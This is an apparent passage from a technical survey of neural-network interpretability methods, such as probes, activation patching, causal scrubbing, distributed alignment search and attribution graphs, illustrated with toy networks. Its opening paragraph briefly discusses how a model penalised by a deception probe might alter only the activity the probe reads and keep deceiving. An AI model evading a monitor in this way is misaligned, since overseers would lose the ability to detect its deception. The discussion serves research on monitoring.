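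The reply is also weaker if something pushes the model to avoid detection. If developers penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects deception, the model could learn to stop deceiving, or it could change only the activity the probe reads. The truth-probe experiment suggests the second outcome is possible, since removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24% but changed only about 6% of the answers. A probe on activity the model needs for its behaviour would probably be harder to evade, though this experiment didn't test that.

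A probe that predicts well also can't always be used to correct a model. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations of Pythia-1.4B towards the probe's answer whenever that answer differed from the model's. This raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training, but lowered it from 25.5% to 23.8% at an early checkpoint.

The early failure occurred even though the activations could affect the output. When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed them towards the correct answer instead of the probe's answer, they repaired 239 of 298 errors, compared with 56. The two interventions are identical whenever the probe is right, so the whole difference comes from cases where the probe was wrong.

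In the counting network, the probe on the CLS token in the middle layers predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token did not change the network's answer. Editing the token would therefore be a poor way to correct the count.

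## Changing activations to test a hypothesis

Correlations and probes can suggest that an activation carries a particular variable. To test this, a researcher can overwrite the activation and check whether the output changes as it would if the variable had changed.

### Copying an activation between runs

In activation patching, the new value comes from a run on another input. The base is the input whose run the researcher alters, and the source is the input that supplies the new value. A full test has five steps:

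1. State which activation carries which variable, and how the output should depend on that variable.
2. Choose a base and a source in which the variable has different values.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activation.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite the same activation with the recorded value, and let the rest of the run continue as usual.
5. Work out what the output should be if the base had the source's value of the variable, and compare this with the actual output.

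Many patching experiments skip the prediction and only measure whether the output changes. Researchers usually call the full test an interchange intervention.

The hand-built network that finds the smaller of two numbers makes a convenient example. On the input (3, 1), its units p and q hold 3 and 0 after the first number, and 0 and 2 after the second. It answers position 1, where the smaller number is. At least two hypotheses about the state after the first number fit this answer:

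- The state holds the first number, and the network compares it with the second.
- The state holds only whether the first number is positive. If it is, the network answers position 1, and otherwise position 0.

The sign rule is wrong, but for independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, it still gives the right position 75% of the time, because a positive number is usually the larger of the two.

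Now take a source that starts with 0.5, which leaves p at 0.5 and q at 0. Copy that state into the run on (3, 1) just before the network reads the 1. The next step gives

p = max(0, 0 − 0.5 + 1) = 0.5

q = max(0, 0.5 − 0 − 1) = 0

The answer changes to position 0, which is what a comparison would produce, since 0.5 is less than 1. Under the sign rule, the answer would have stayed at position 1, because 0.5 is still positive.

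The result depends on choosing a source for which the two hypotheses make different predictions. With a source that starts with 2, both predict position 1, and with one that starts with −1, both predict position 0. In either case, the network would have matched both predictions.

This patch also replaces the network's entire state, so it has the same effect as running the network on (0.5, 1). Changing only the inputs would have ruled out the sign rule just as well. Patching provides new information when it replaces only part of the state, as in the next table, where the base is (3, 1), the source is (1, 3), and the patch comes after the second number.

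| Copied from the source | p, q | Logits for positions 0 and 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | Position 1 |
| p only | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | Tie |
| q only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Tie |
| Both | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | Position 0 |

The answer depends on p − q, which neither unit represents alone. Copying one unit's activation moves the difference only halfway, from −2 to 0, so a researcher who patched one unit at a time between these two runs would never see the answer reverse.

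### Three kinds of ablation

An ablation removes the information in an activation instead of replacing it with a chosen alternative. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on a random input. The choice of ablation matters even in a network with two units. This table shows the effect of ablating p after the second number, for the same Gaussian inputs.

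| Replacement for p | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Its average, 0.56 | 84.5% | 0% | 15.5% |
| Its value on a random input | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |

Mean ablation makes p look least important. Whenever the first number is smaller, q is 0 and any positive value of p gives the right answer, so a constant works as well as the real activation.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling a component's activation rather than setting it to zero or its average. People who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work with anything in its place. Resampling keeps the activation within its usual range but breaks its link with the current input. Zero or the average may be a value that the rest of the network never normally receives, and a constant also removes variation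 that the network may rely on.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes these tests systematic. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables and assigns a part of the network to each variable. In the theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop in *Causal Abstraction*, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as intervening on the matching part of the network.

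Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = interventions where the network and the algorithm give the same output / all interventions tested

If we copy the two-number network's state after the first number from random sources into random bases, the comparison hypothesis scores 100% and the sign rule 75%.

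These scores depend on which interventions we include, and according to *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), the theory doesn't specify which to evaluate. If every source started with a number above 3 or below −3, the sign rule would score over 99%, because the second number is almost never that extreme. If the base and the source are always the same input, the score is the algorithm's ordinary agreement with the network, as *Causal Abstraction* points out, and the interventions test nothing. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose their pairs.

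### Searching for the right subspace

In the two-number network, we could see from the weights that p − q was the variable to patch. In a larger network, a variable may be spread over hundreds of units in unknown proportions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for these proportions by gradient descent. Earlier work tried possible assignments of variables to units one by one, which is slow and can miss the best assignment.

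DAS rotates the activations h into new coordinates z = Qh, where Q is a rotation matrix. It then copies only the first few coordinates from the source and rotates the result back:

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh_base + DQh_source]

D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each coordinate to copy and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts Q, but not the network, until the patched network gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures the score on new pairs of inputs.

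For the two-number network, the correct rotation is 45 degrees, which gives the coordinates (p − q)/√2 and (p + q)/√2. Take the base input (1, 3), whose final state (p, q) is (2, 0), and the source input (5, 1), whose final state is (0, 4). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base sets p − q to −4 and leaves p + q at 2, so p = −1 and q = 3. The network now answers position 1, as it should. But p is the output of a ReLU, which can never be negative, so even a patch on the right variable can put the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

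### How networks count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used DAS to study how networks count. Each training sequence contained between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols, a trigger symbol, the same number of response symbols, and an end symbol. No symbol stood for a number. The team trained recurrent networks and small transformers to over 99% accuracy, then compared the recurrent networks with two programs:

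- Up-Down keeps one count, which rises with each demonstration symbol and falls with each response. It stops when the count reaches 0.
- Up-Up keeps separate counts of demonstrations and responses. It stops when they are equal.

Suppose the base has five demonstrations and two responses so far, and the source has four demonstrations and three responses. The Up-Down count is 3 in the base and 1 in the source, so copying the source's count into the base should make the network produce one more response and stop. In Up-Up, copying the demonstration count changes it from 5 to 4, so the network should produce two more responses.

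Up-Down scored higher in the recurrent networks that used different symbols for demonstrations and responses. These networks seem to store how many responses remain, which is a difference between two counts.

The experiment also shows that a strong correlation can reveal little about a network's computation. In one recurrent network with 20 units, the activations of two units followed the count. When Grant and colleagues copied both units from one run to another, the network behaved as if the count had changed in only 39.9% of trials, and its errors showed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. When they instead copied the activity along a single learned direction across all 20 units, the network behaved as if the count had changed in 82.6% of trials. This comparison slightly favours the direction, because the team trained it on the intervention task itself but picked the two units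 by eye.

The transformers worked differently. In a two-layer transformer, the team replaced the entire state at the latest position, after the first layer, with a state from another sequence. If that state had held a running count, the network should have continued from the new count. Instead, it finished the original sequence correctly 96.4% of the time. It apparently recomputes the count from the earlier symbols at every step, so replacing the state has little effect.

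Even the recurrent networks matched a program only approximately. Copying the count failed more often when the numbers were large or when the base and source counts were far apart. A whole-number variable in a program would not have this problem. Grant and colleagues call the networks' variables "graded", meaning they behave partly like continuous quantities.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes an activation that should affect the output if the hypothesis is true, and checks that the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing checks that performance stays the same when all the activations that should not matter are changed at once.

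Redwood Research explains the method with a network that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second is, D computes whether either is, and C doesn't affect the output. If this is right, replacing A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) shouldn't change the output, because the first number is above 3 in both. Replacing C's activation with one from any other input shouldn't change the output either.

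The algorithm works backwards from the output, making as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. For each component in the hypothesis, it picks a random input that gives that component's variable the same value, then repeats the procedure for the components that feed into it. Components outside the hypothesis get activations from random inputs. The final run therefore combines activations from many inputs. If average performance falls, the hypothesis omits something the network uses.

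Three hypotheses about the two-number network's state after the first number show how this works.

| What the state carries, according to the hypothesis | Where the replacement comes from | Accuracy after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| The first number | Runs with the same first number | 100% |
| Only the sign of the first number | Runs where it has the same sign | 83% |
| Nothing relevant | Any run | 67% |

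A replacement changes the answer only if the second number lies between the old and new first numbers. For three independent draws, this happens a third of the time, which explains the 67%. If the old and new first numbers have the same sign, the second must share that sign to lie between them, so the chance is one in six. Matching the sign therefore preserves more answers than replacing at random, but accuracy still falls, which shows that the state carries more than the sign.

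With this method, researchers can start with a broad hypothesis and make it more specific while watching the effect on performance. Redwood Research applied it to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In one hypothesis, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner.

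A hypothesis can pass this test and still be incomplete. Suppose we claim that the two-number network's final state carries only which number is smaller. Copying in the final state from any other run with the same order keeps the accuracy at 100% and leaves the average loss unchanged, since the sizes of the differences have the same distribution as before. But the hypothesis leaves out the size of the difference, which sets the network's confidence on each pair. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

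### Backup components

Interventions have their own failures. One of the best documented occurs when later components compensate for an ablation. Suppose two units receive a positive number x, and the output is m + b:

m = x

b = max(0, x − m)

In a normal run, b is 0 and m supplies the whole output. If we set m to 0, b becomes x and the output stays the same. Setting only b to 0 also changes nothing. Setting both to 0 reduces the output to 0, so testing each unit separately could wrongly suggest that neither matters.

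In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers react. In the two-unit example, m has a direct effect of x and a total effect of 0.

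McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, when they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Other attention layers barely changed. Some later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units and would have been an obvious cause of such backups.

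Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, confirmed that self-repair is common. They ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using the full range of training text instead of a narrow task. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect.

Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm and needs no backup component. In the earlier LayerNorm example, ablating the unit reduces the vector's length from 5 back to 3, so LayerNorm makes everything else two-thirds larger. If the remaining contributions favour the same answer, its logit recovers some of what it lost. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that contribute to the repair.

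A large effect from an ablation is therefore better evidence than a small one. If ablating a component has little effect, the researcher can compare its direct and total effects, or ablate it together with the components that become more active when it is removed. The second test would expose m and b. That test becomes harder when there may be several backups, since 1,000 components already form almost half a million pairs.

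### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

The opposite error is to find an effect in a part of the network that normally has none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Makelov and colleagues (2023), who warned that patching a subspace can activate a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use.

It takes only three units to produce this illusion. Let the input x be 1 or −1, and let

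u₁ = x

u₂ = 0

u₃ = x

The output is u₃ + 2u₂, which always equals x. The output does not depend on u₁, and u₂ is dormant because it is always 0, so only u₃ carries x to the output.

Now suppose we patch the direction that weights u₁ and u₂ equally. With x = 1 in the base and x = −1 in the source, the patch has to change u₁ + u₂ from 1 to −1. It splits this change evenly between the two units, so the state goes from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1). The output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, the same as if we had changed x.

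The patch gives the right output for every base and source, so it scores 100%, even though it leaves u₃ unchanged. It works because u₁ differs between the two runs, and the patch converts part of that difference into a value of u₂ that never occurs in a normal run. DAS searches for any direction that produces the right outputs, so it could easily find this one.

Patching the units separately shows the problem. Copying u₁ alone has no effect because the output doesn't depend on it, and copying u₂ alone has no effect because u₂ is 0 in both runs. Copying u₃ alone changes the output from 1 to −1. In the two-number network, by contrast, copying either p or q alone changed the logits.

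Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024 disputing the illusion argument. The two sides may disagree less than this suggests, because Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. It is difficult to decide which patches are illusions. A patch can produce an activation that never occurs normally without being an illusion. In the two-number network, patching the correct variable, p − q, set a ReLU unit to −1, a value it never outputs in ordinary runs. It seems more useful to check whether each part of the patched direction both varies with the input and affects the output in ordinary runs.

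### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS allows only rotations, but researchers sometimes relax this restriction when the scores are low. Grant and colleagues did so for recurrent networks that used the same symbol for demonstrations and responses, allowing any invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. The scores rose above 95% for both Up-Down and Up-Up, so they did not distinguish between the two programs. This is probably because the single count in Up-Down is the difference between the two counts in Up-Up, so a linear map can construct one from the other. Linear maps did not fit every program, though. Another scored only 72.2% on one task and 89.4% on the other.

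*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables only has to be invertible, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it.

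The proof shows that if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs, and store it in a separate coordinate. After the researcher swaps that coordinate, the inverse map can select an activation that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the final activation into an answer.

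Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. In one task, Pythia language models read a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and had to name the recipient. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the score was 100% even for models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the network can do the task. In a version of Pythia that learned the task about 3,000 steps into training, the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training began.

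Non-linear probes on the Othello network had a similar problem, since the probes themselves could compute a disc's colour from "mine" and "yours". Intervening does not remove the problem, because the researcher still has to choose how complicated a map to allow.

The maps worked on new test sentences, but failed when those sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. In another task, where a network compared pairs of inputs, no map scored much above 50% for an algorithm that stored a copy of the first input. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this. Their theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could find it with limited data.

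The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, and there is some support for this. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's score rose during training at roughly the same time as the model's accuracy. Linear maps also make practical sense because a layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can use a linearly stored variable directly. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that it too had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to choose between a simpler map and a more accurate one.

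### Several explanations that all pass

Even simple tests can support more than one explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy networks exhaustively and found multiple incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in networks with random weights. This happened whether they located a circuit and then interpreted it or started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network.

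When units are redundant, the same kind of test can confirm contradictory hypotheses. Suppose x is 0 or 1, two units both hold x, and the output is the larger of their two values. One researcher claims that the first unit produces the output and the second is irrelevant. They test this by setting the second unit to 0, and the output is still right every time. Another researcher makes the opposite claim and confirms it by setting the first unit to 0. Each has found a circuit that is sufficient by itself, and the two circuits share no units.

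Resampling would reveal both mistakes. If we replace the supposedly irrelevant unit's value with its value on a random input, the output is wrong whenever x is 0 and the replacement is 1, which is a quarter of the time. More accurately, the output is 1 if either unit is 1, and is 0 otherwise.

Other cases are harder to settle. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence usually identifies a group of explanations rather than one, and that the size of the group depends on which interventions are available. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, they differ only in description, as with "mine" and "belongs to the player who just moved". If they predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried, researchers should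 try it to distinguish between them.

Copies of the network with random weights are a useful control here, as they are for probes, if the researcher allows the same kind of map for the trained network and the copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this test but calls it a very low bar. A trained network can do better than its random copies and still have several competing explanations.

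*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three more demanding standards into statistical tests: the circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be confined to that circuit, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary parts. The paper applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. In the redundant network above, each one-unit circuit would pass a test of preserved behaviour that used zero ablation, but would fail a test of whether the behaviour was confined to it, because the other unit can produce the same output alone.

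The choice of inputs can also leave an explanation ambiguous, as it did for the mouse in the maze. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, all the positive reviews in a dataset are about comedies and all the negative ones are about horror films, so copying an activation between a positive and a negative review may transfer the sentiment, the topic or both. To separate the two, the researcher needs a positive review of a horror film.

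## Tracing the computation through the weights

An intervention shows what happens when an activation changes, but researchers have to choose which one to change, and several explanations can pass the same test. Another approach is to use the weights, which contain the whole computation, to work out how the network produces each activation and what later layers do with it.

### What a unit adds to the output

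A unit's contribution combines its activation with its effect on the output. The simplest version multiplies the activation h by the slope of the output y:

contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

On message D in the toy spam filter, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 4. The spam logit is h₁ + h₂, so the two units contribute 1 and 4. The not-spam logit is 3 − h₁, so they contribute −1 and 0. The activations alone don't show that h₂, the more active unit, has no effect on the not-spam logit, or that h₁ raises the spam logit and lowers the not-spam logit.

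In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how much units inside ResNet-50, an image classifier, contributed to the network's highest logit for each of 50,000 photographs. Their method, CODEC, applies integrated gradients to these internal units instead of to the network's inputs.

Only a small share of the channels contributed much to any one decision. Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer the researchers examined, and became more so with depth. Contributions can also be positive or negative, while activations after a ReLU are never negative. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the top logit at some places in an image tended to lower it strongly at others. This link weakened with depth, which surprised the researchers.

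They then trained an SAE on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. These groups matched image classes better than groups found from activations, especially in the middle layers. The comparison is a little unfair because the top logit is usually the correct class's logit, so the contributions already include information about the network's answer that the activations at that layer may not make explicit.

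The interventions are better evidence. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, disabling the target class took fewer removals when channels were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation. Choosing by contribution also worked better in a vision transformer, although the removals worked less well there overall. Melander and colleagues have not yet used CODEC to interpret a language model.

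### Effects that cancel along different paths

A unit's contribution is the net of its effects, so it can be 0 because those effects cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, divide the output among paths instead of units. A path takes one unit from each layer it passes through. Its contribution is the product of the slopes along it, added up as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its real value. All the paths' contributions sum exactly to the change in the output.

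Their toy network has inputs a and b, a middle unit c = ab, and the output

d = a + b − c

If 0 means off and 2 means on, d is the exclusive-or of the two inputs, which is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The network also accepts negative inputs and inputs between 0 and 2. The table uses a baseline of 0 for both inputs.

| Path | Contribution | When a = −1 and b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
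| a → d | a | −1 |
| a → c → d | −ab/2 | 1 |
| b → c → d | −ab/2 | 1 |
| b → d | b | 2 |
| Total | a + b − ab | 3 |

The factor of ½ comes from averaging the slope along the straight line. When the inputs have covered a fraction α of the distance, b has reached only a fraction α of its final value, so the slope from a through c is −αb. This averages to −b/2 over the line, and multiplying by the change in a gives −ab/2.

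In the last column, a lowers the output by 1 directly and raises it by 1 through c. Its net contribution is 0, even though setting a to 0 reduces the output from 3 to 2, so a could be wrongly dismissed as irrelevant in an analysis of single units. With b present, a = −1 therefore adds 1 to the output. If b were 0, changing a from 0 to −1 would reduce the output from 0 to −1. The net contribution is the average of these two effects. It equals the Shapley value in this network and can mislead in the same way.

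Liu and colleagues found a similar case in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One unit in the first layer was active on images of a 3 but added almost nothing to the logit for 3. Of the 16,384 paths from this unit through the next two layers to that logit, some had strong positive effects and others strong negative ones. The positive and negative totals were about as large as in cases where the unit had a big net effect, but here they nearly cancelled.

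Cancellation was common across the first layer, and the ratio of total effects to net effect was about three times as large for paths as for single connections. Some increase is inevitable, since splitting a sum into finer parts can never reduce their total size. Three networks trained from different random starts gave nearly the same distribution, so the amount of cancellation seems typical of such networks.

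Networks also have many paths. A search algorithm in the paper found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop. In a smaller network with over a billion paths, fewer than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half the output, whereas it took nearly 10% of the units in a layer to do the same. Although the share of paths is smaller, the path description could be far longer to read, because 0.1% of 1.6 billion paths is 1.6 million, while 10% of a 128-unit layer is 13 units.

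### Attribution graphs for language models

Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so paths between them would be hard to interpret even if there were few. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trace connections between learned features. They train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers from their inputs. Only a few of its features are active at a time. They then substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward layers to get a replacement model.

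The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the method adds a correction wherever its activations differ from the original's. It also fixes the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisors at the values they took on that prompt. Between one active feature and the next, everything is then linear. If the source feature has activation a, and w is the total weight from it to the target, the edge between them is

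edge = a × w

Suppose a target feature receives a total input of 5. One source has activation 2 and weight 1.5, so it contributes 3. Another source contributes 1, and the correction contributes the remaining 1. The graph would account for four-fifths of the input and show the rest as error.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas helped activate features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", as expected from the graph. This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

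The graphs leave a lot out. Without the corrections, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The Anthropic researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Fixing the attention weights also hides part of the computation. The Clock algorithm for modular addition uses attention to multiply values from one number by values from the other. With the attention weights fixed, one factor becomes a constant, and the graph shows only an ordinary weighted connection. A later Anthropic paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), splits attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which should recover some of the hidden computation.

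### Features of the activations or of the model

Some methods break up a layer's activations without looking at how the model uses them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that any such method will probably find features of the activations, which are patterns that describe the data passing through the layer. These may differ from the features of the model, which its computations are built around.

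Two units are enough to prove the point. Let

u = max(0, x)

v = max(0, −x)

Two networks have the same hidden units, u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x), but one outputs u + v, which is |x|, and the other outputs u − v, which is x. Their hidden activations are identical on every input, so an SAE or a principal component analysis would return the same features for both. If x is Gaussian with mean 0, the first principal component is u − v, with 73% of the variance. The second network outputs this component, but the first network's output weights are orthogonal to it.

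Apollo Research uses a larger version, with ten ReLU units that together approximate x². The output depends on only one direction in this ten-dimensional layer, and the other nine are by-products. A reader tried principal component analysis on such a network and found that the second component only roughly resembled x². Another reader pointed out that the output's gradient with respect to the activations gives the right direction, because it is proportional to the output weights. In a real model, many such calculations would overlap in one layer, and the by-products might look meaningful when researchers examine the inputs that activate them most.

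Another of Apollo's examples involves four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn one each for blue, red, square and circle, with two active for each object. But training rewards it for keeping as few features active as possible, so it will learn one feature for each kind of object instead. The activations would then seem to contain "blue square" as a basic concept, although nothing in the model uses it.

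Correlated inputs also make activations misleading, because activations reflect patterns in the data that the model never uses. If two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, the activations will trace a curve too, even if the model processes the inputs independently.

Readers of the post mostly accepted the examples but disagreed about how much they matter. One replied that a layer's activations contain everything the model needs for its prediction, which makes them a good place to start. Another was unsure whether studying activations helps us understand the weights, and how far toy examples apply to real models. A third noted that SAEs can sometimes recover separate parts such as colour and shape. Apollo Research agreed, but said that a single layer's activations still can't show whether the model uses the parts or the combinations.

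The argument seems right about what activations can prove, and the two-unit example is decisive. It is weaker as a prediction that activation methods will usually fail, because that depends on how often the patterns in the data differ from the model's features. Contributions partly answer the objection because they include the slope of the output. Transcoders also help because they model what a layer does as well as what it contains. Apollo doubts that any public method, in its basic version, handles all of Apollo's examples.

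### Splitting the weights

Apollo proposed decomposing the weights directly, without first finding features in the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) presents a method for this, which writes the network's weights as a sum of parts. Training adjusts the parts so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed for any one input, and each is simple.

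For example, suppose a layer computes 2x₁ in one unit and 3x₂ in another, and x₁ and x₂ are never both non-zero. Its weight matrix splits into

(2 0; 0 3) = (2 0; 0 0) + (0 0; 0 3)

where the semicolons separate rows. Each part is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes to one direction. Only one part is needed on each input, and no other split into two rank-one matrices has that property. If x₁ and x₂ were always both active, many splits would do equally well. So parameter decomposition still depends on the data, although it can't invent a feature that the weights never read.

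*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method easier to scale. It uses only rank-one parts and predicts how much each one matters on a given input. Training then weakens the supposedly unimportant parts by random amounts, and the output should stay the same. This resembles causal scrubbing but applies to weights instead of activations. The new version recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks more accurately than its predecessor. The right decomposition of a large language model isn't known in advance, so researchers would need another way to tell whether the parts explain the model.

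### Predicting accuracy from the weights

ARC proposes a test of whether someone understands why a network performs well. The person should be able to deduce the network's performance from its weights, without measuring it on examples. ARC calls the deduced performance a mechanistic estimate.

For example, in the trained ten-weight network that finds the smaller of two numbers, the difference between the logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that vary across six regions. The network is right if this difference is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

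In four of the regions, it is always right. For example, if both numbers are positive and x₁ is larger, then having a₁ larger than a₀ only makes the difference more negative. Errors can occur only in the other two regions, where a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. There, the network changes its answer on the line

x₁ = (a₀/a₁)x₀

instead of on the line x₁ = x₀. The slopes of the two lines differ by about 1/2,048. Near 45 degrees, a small change in slope changes the angle by half as much, so the lines are about 1/4,096 of a radian apart. The network is wrong between them, on both sides of the origin, which makes a total angle of 1/2,048. Independent Gaussian inputs with equal variance are equally likely to lie in any direction, and a full circle is 2π radians. The error rate is therefore

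(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, while random sampling would need tens of thousands of examples to be as precise.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that an estimate reflects understanding, because a long enough list of special cases could also give the right number. ARC's stricter measure, surprise accounting, counts the bits of surprise in everything the explanation had to check. A yes-or-no fact with even odds adds 1 bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 (2¹¹) chance adds 11 bits.

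| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights from the old state to the new one is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of 4 regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2,048 in each of 2 regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The total also includes any surprise left over after the explanation, but there is close to none here because the estimate is almost exact. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Forty bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ almost equal, but ARC didn't measure the optimisation independently.

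### Why the method fails at 432 weights

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical. The two-number network applies ReLU four times, twice at each step, which allows at most 16 combinations of active and inactive units. The network for ten numbers applies it 160 times, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Most of these can never occur, but the number that can occur grows exponentially with the number of steps.

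The surprise of an explanation grows with the number of regions it covers separately. At 32 bits each, 432 weights hold 13,824 bits, so the optimisation cannot have used more than that. An explanation that used even 1 bit for each of 14,000 regions would exceed this limit.

Symmetries can make small networks easier to analyse. ARC studied a 32-weight network that finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. It roughly matched the efficiency of sampling by treating regions that behave almost alike as one, and it thinks it more or less understands the network. For the 432-weight network, ARC looked for features instead and found the running maxima described earlier. Those formulas are approximate, with errors that build up in the more complex units, and they leave most of the units unexplained. ARC expects that an adequate estimate would have to combine features with checking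 of regions, mostly by algorithm.

In January 2026, ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling. A single estimate could be close by luck, so the method also has to work on average when noise changes the weights. Sampling is hard to beat on a network this small. Ten thousand random lists would give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and take about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do easily.

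Nobody appears to have met the challenge yet. The closest progress is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studies untrained ReLU networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate approximate means and covariances for each layer in turn. More accurate versions also track higher-order statistics, which describe how far the activations depart from a Gaussian. These statistics are still correlations, but the algorithm derives them from the weights instead of measuring them on examples.

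The algorithm beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude and in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also proved an advantage for wide enough networks of fixed depth, but the proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU.

ARC says these methods break down as networks get deeper, and it launched a contest in 2026 to improve them. Good estimates for trained networks remain difficult "even for tiny models", according to the contest announcement. ARC hopes to start with estimates for random networks and update them at each step of training, but nobody has shown that this works.

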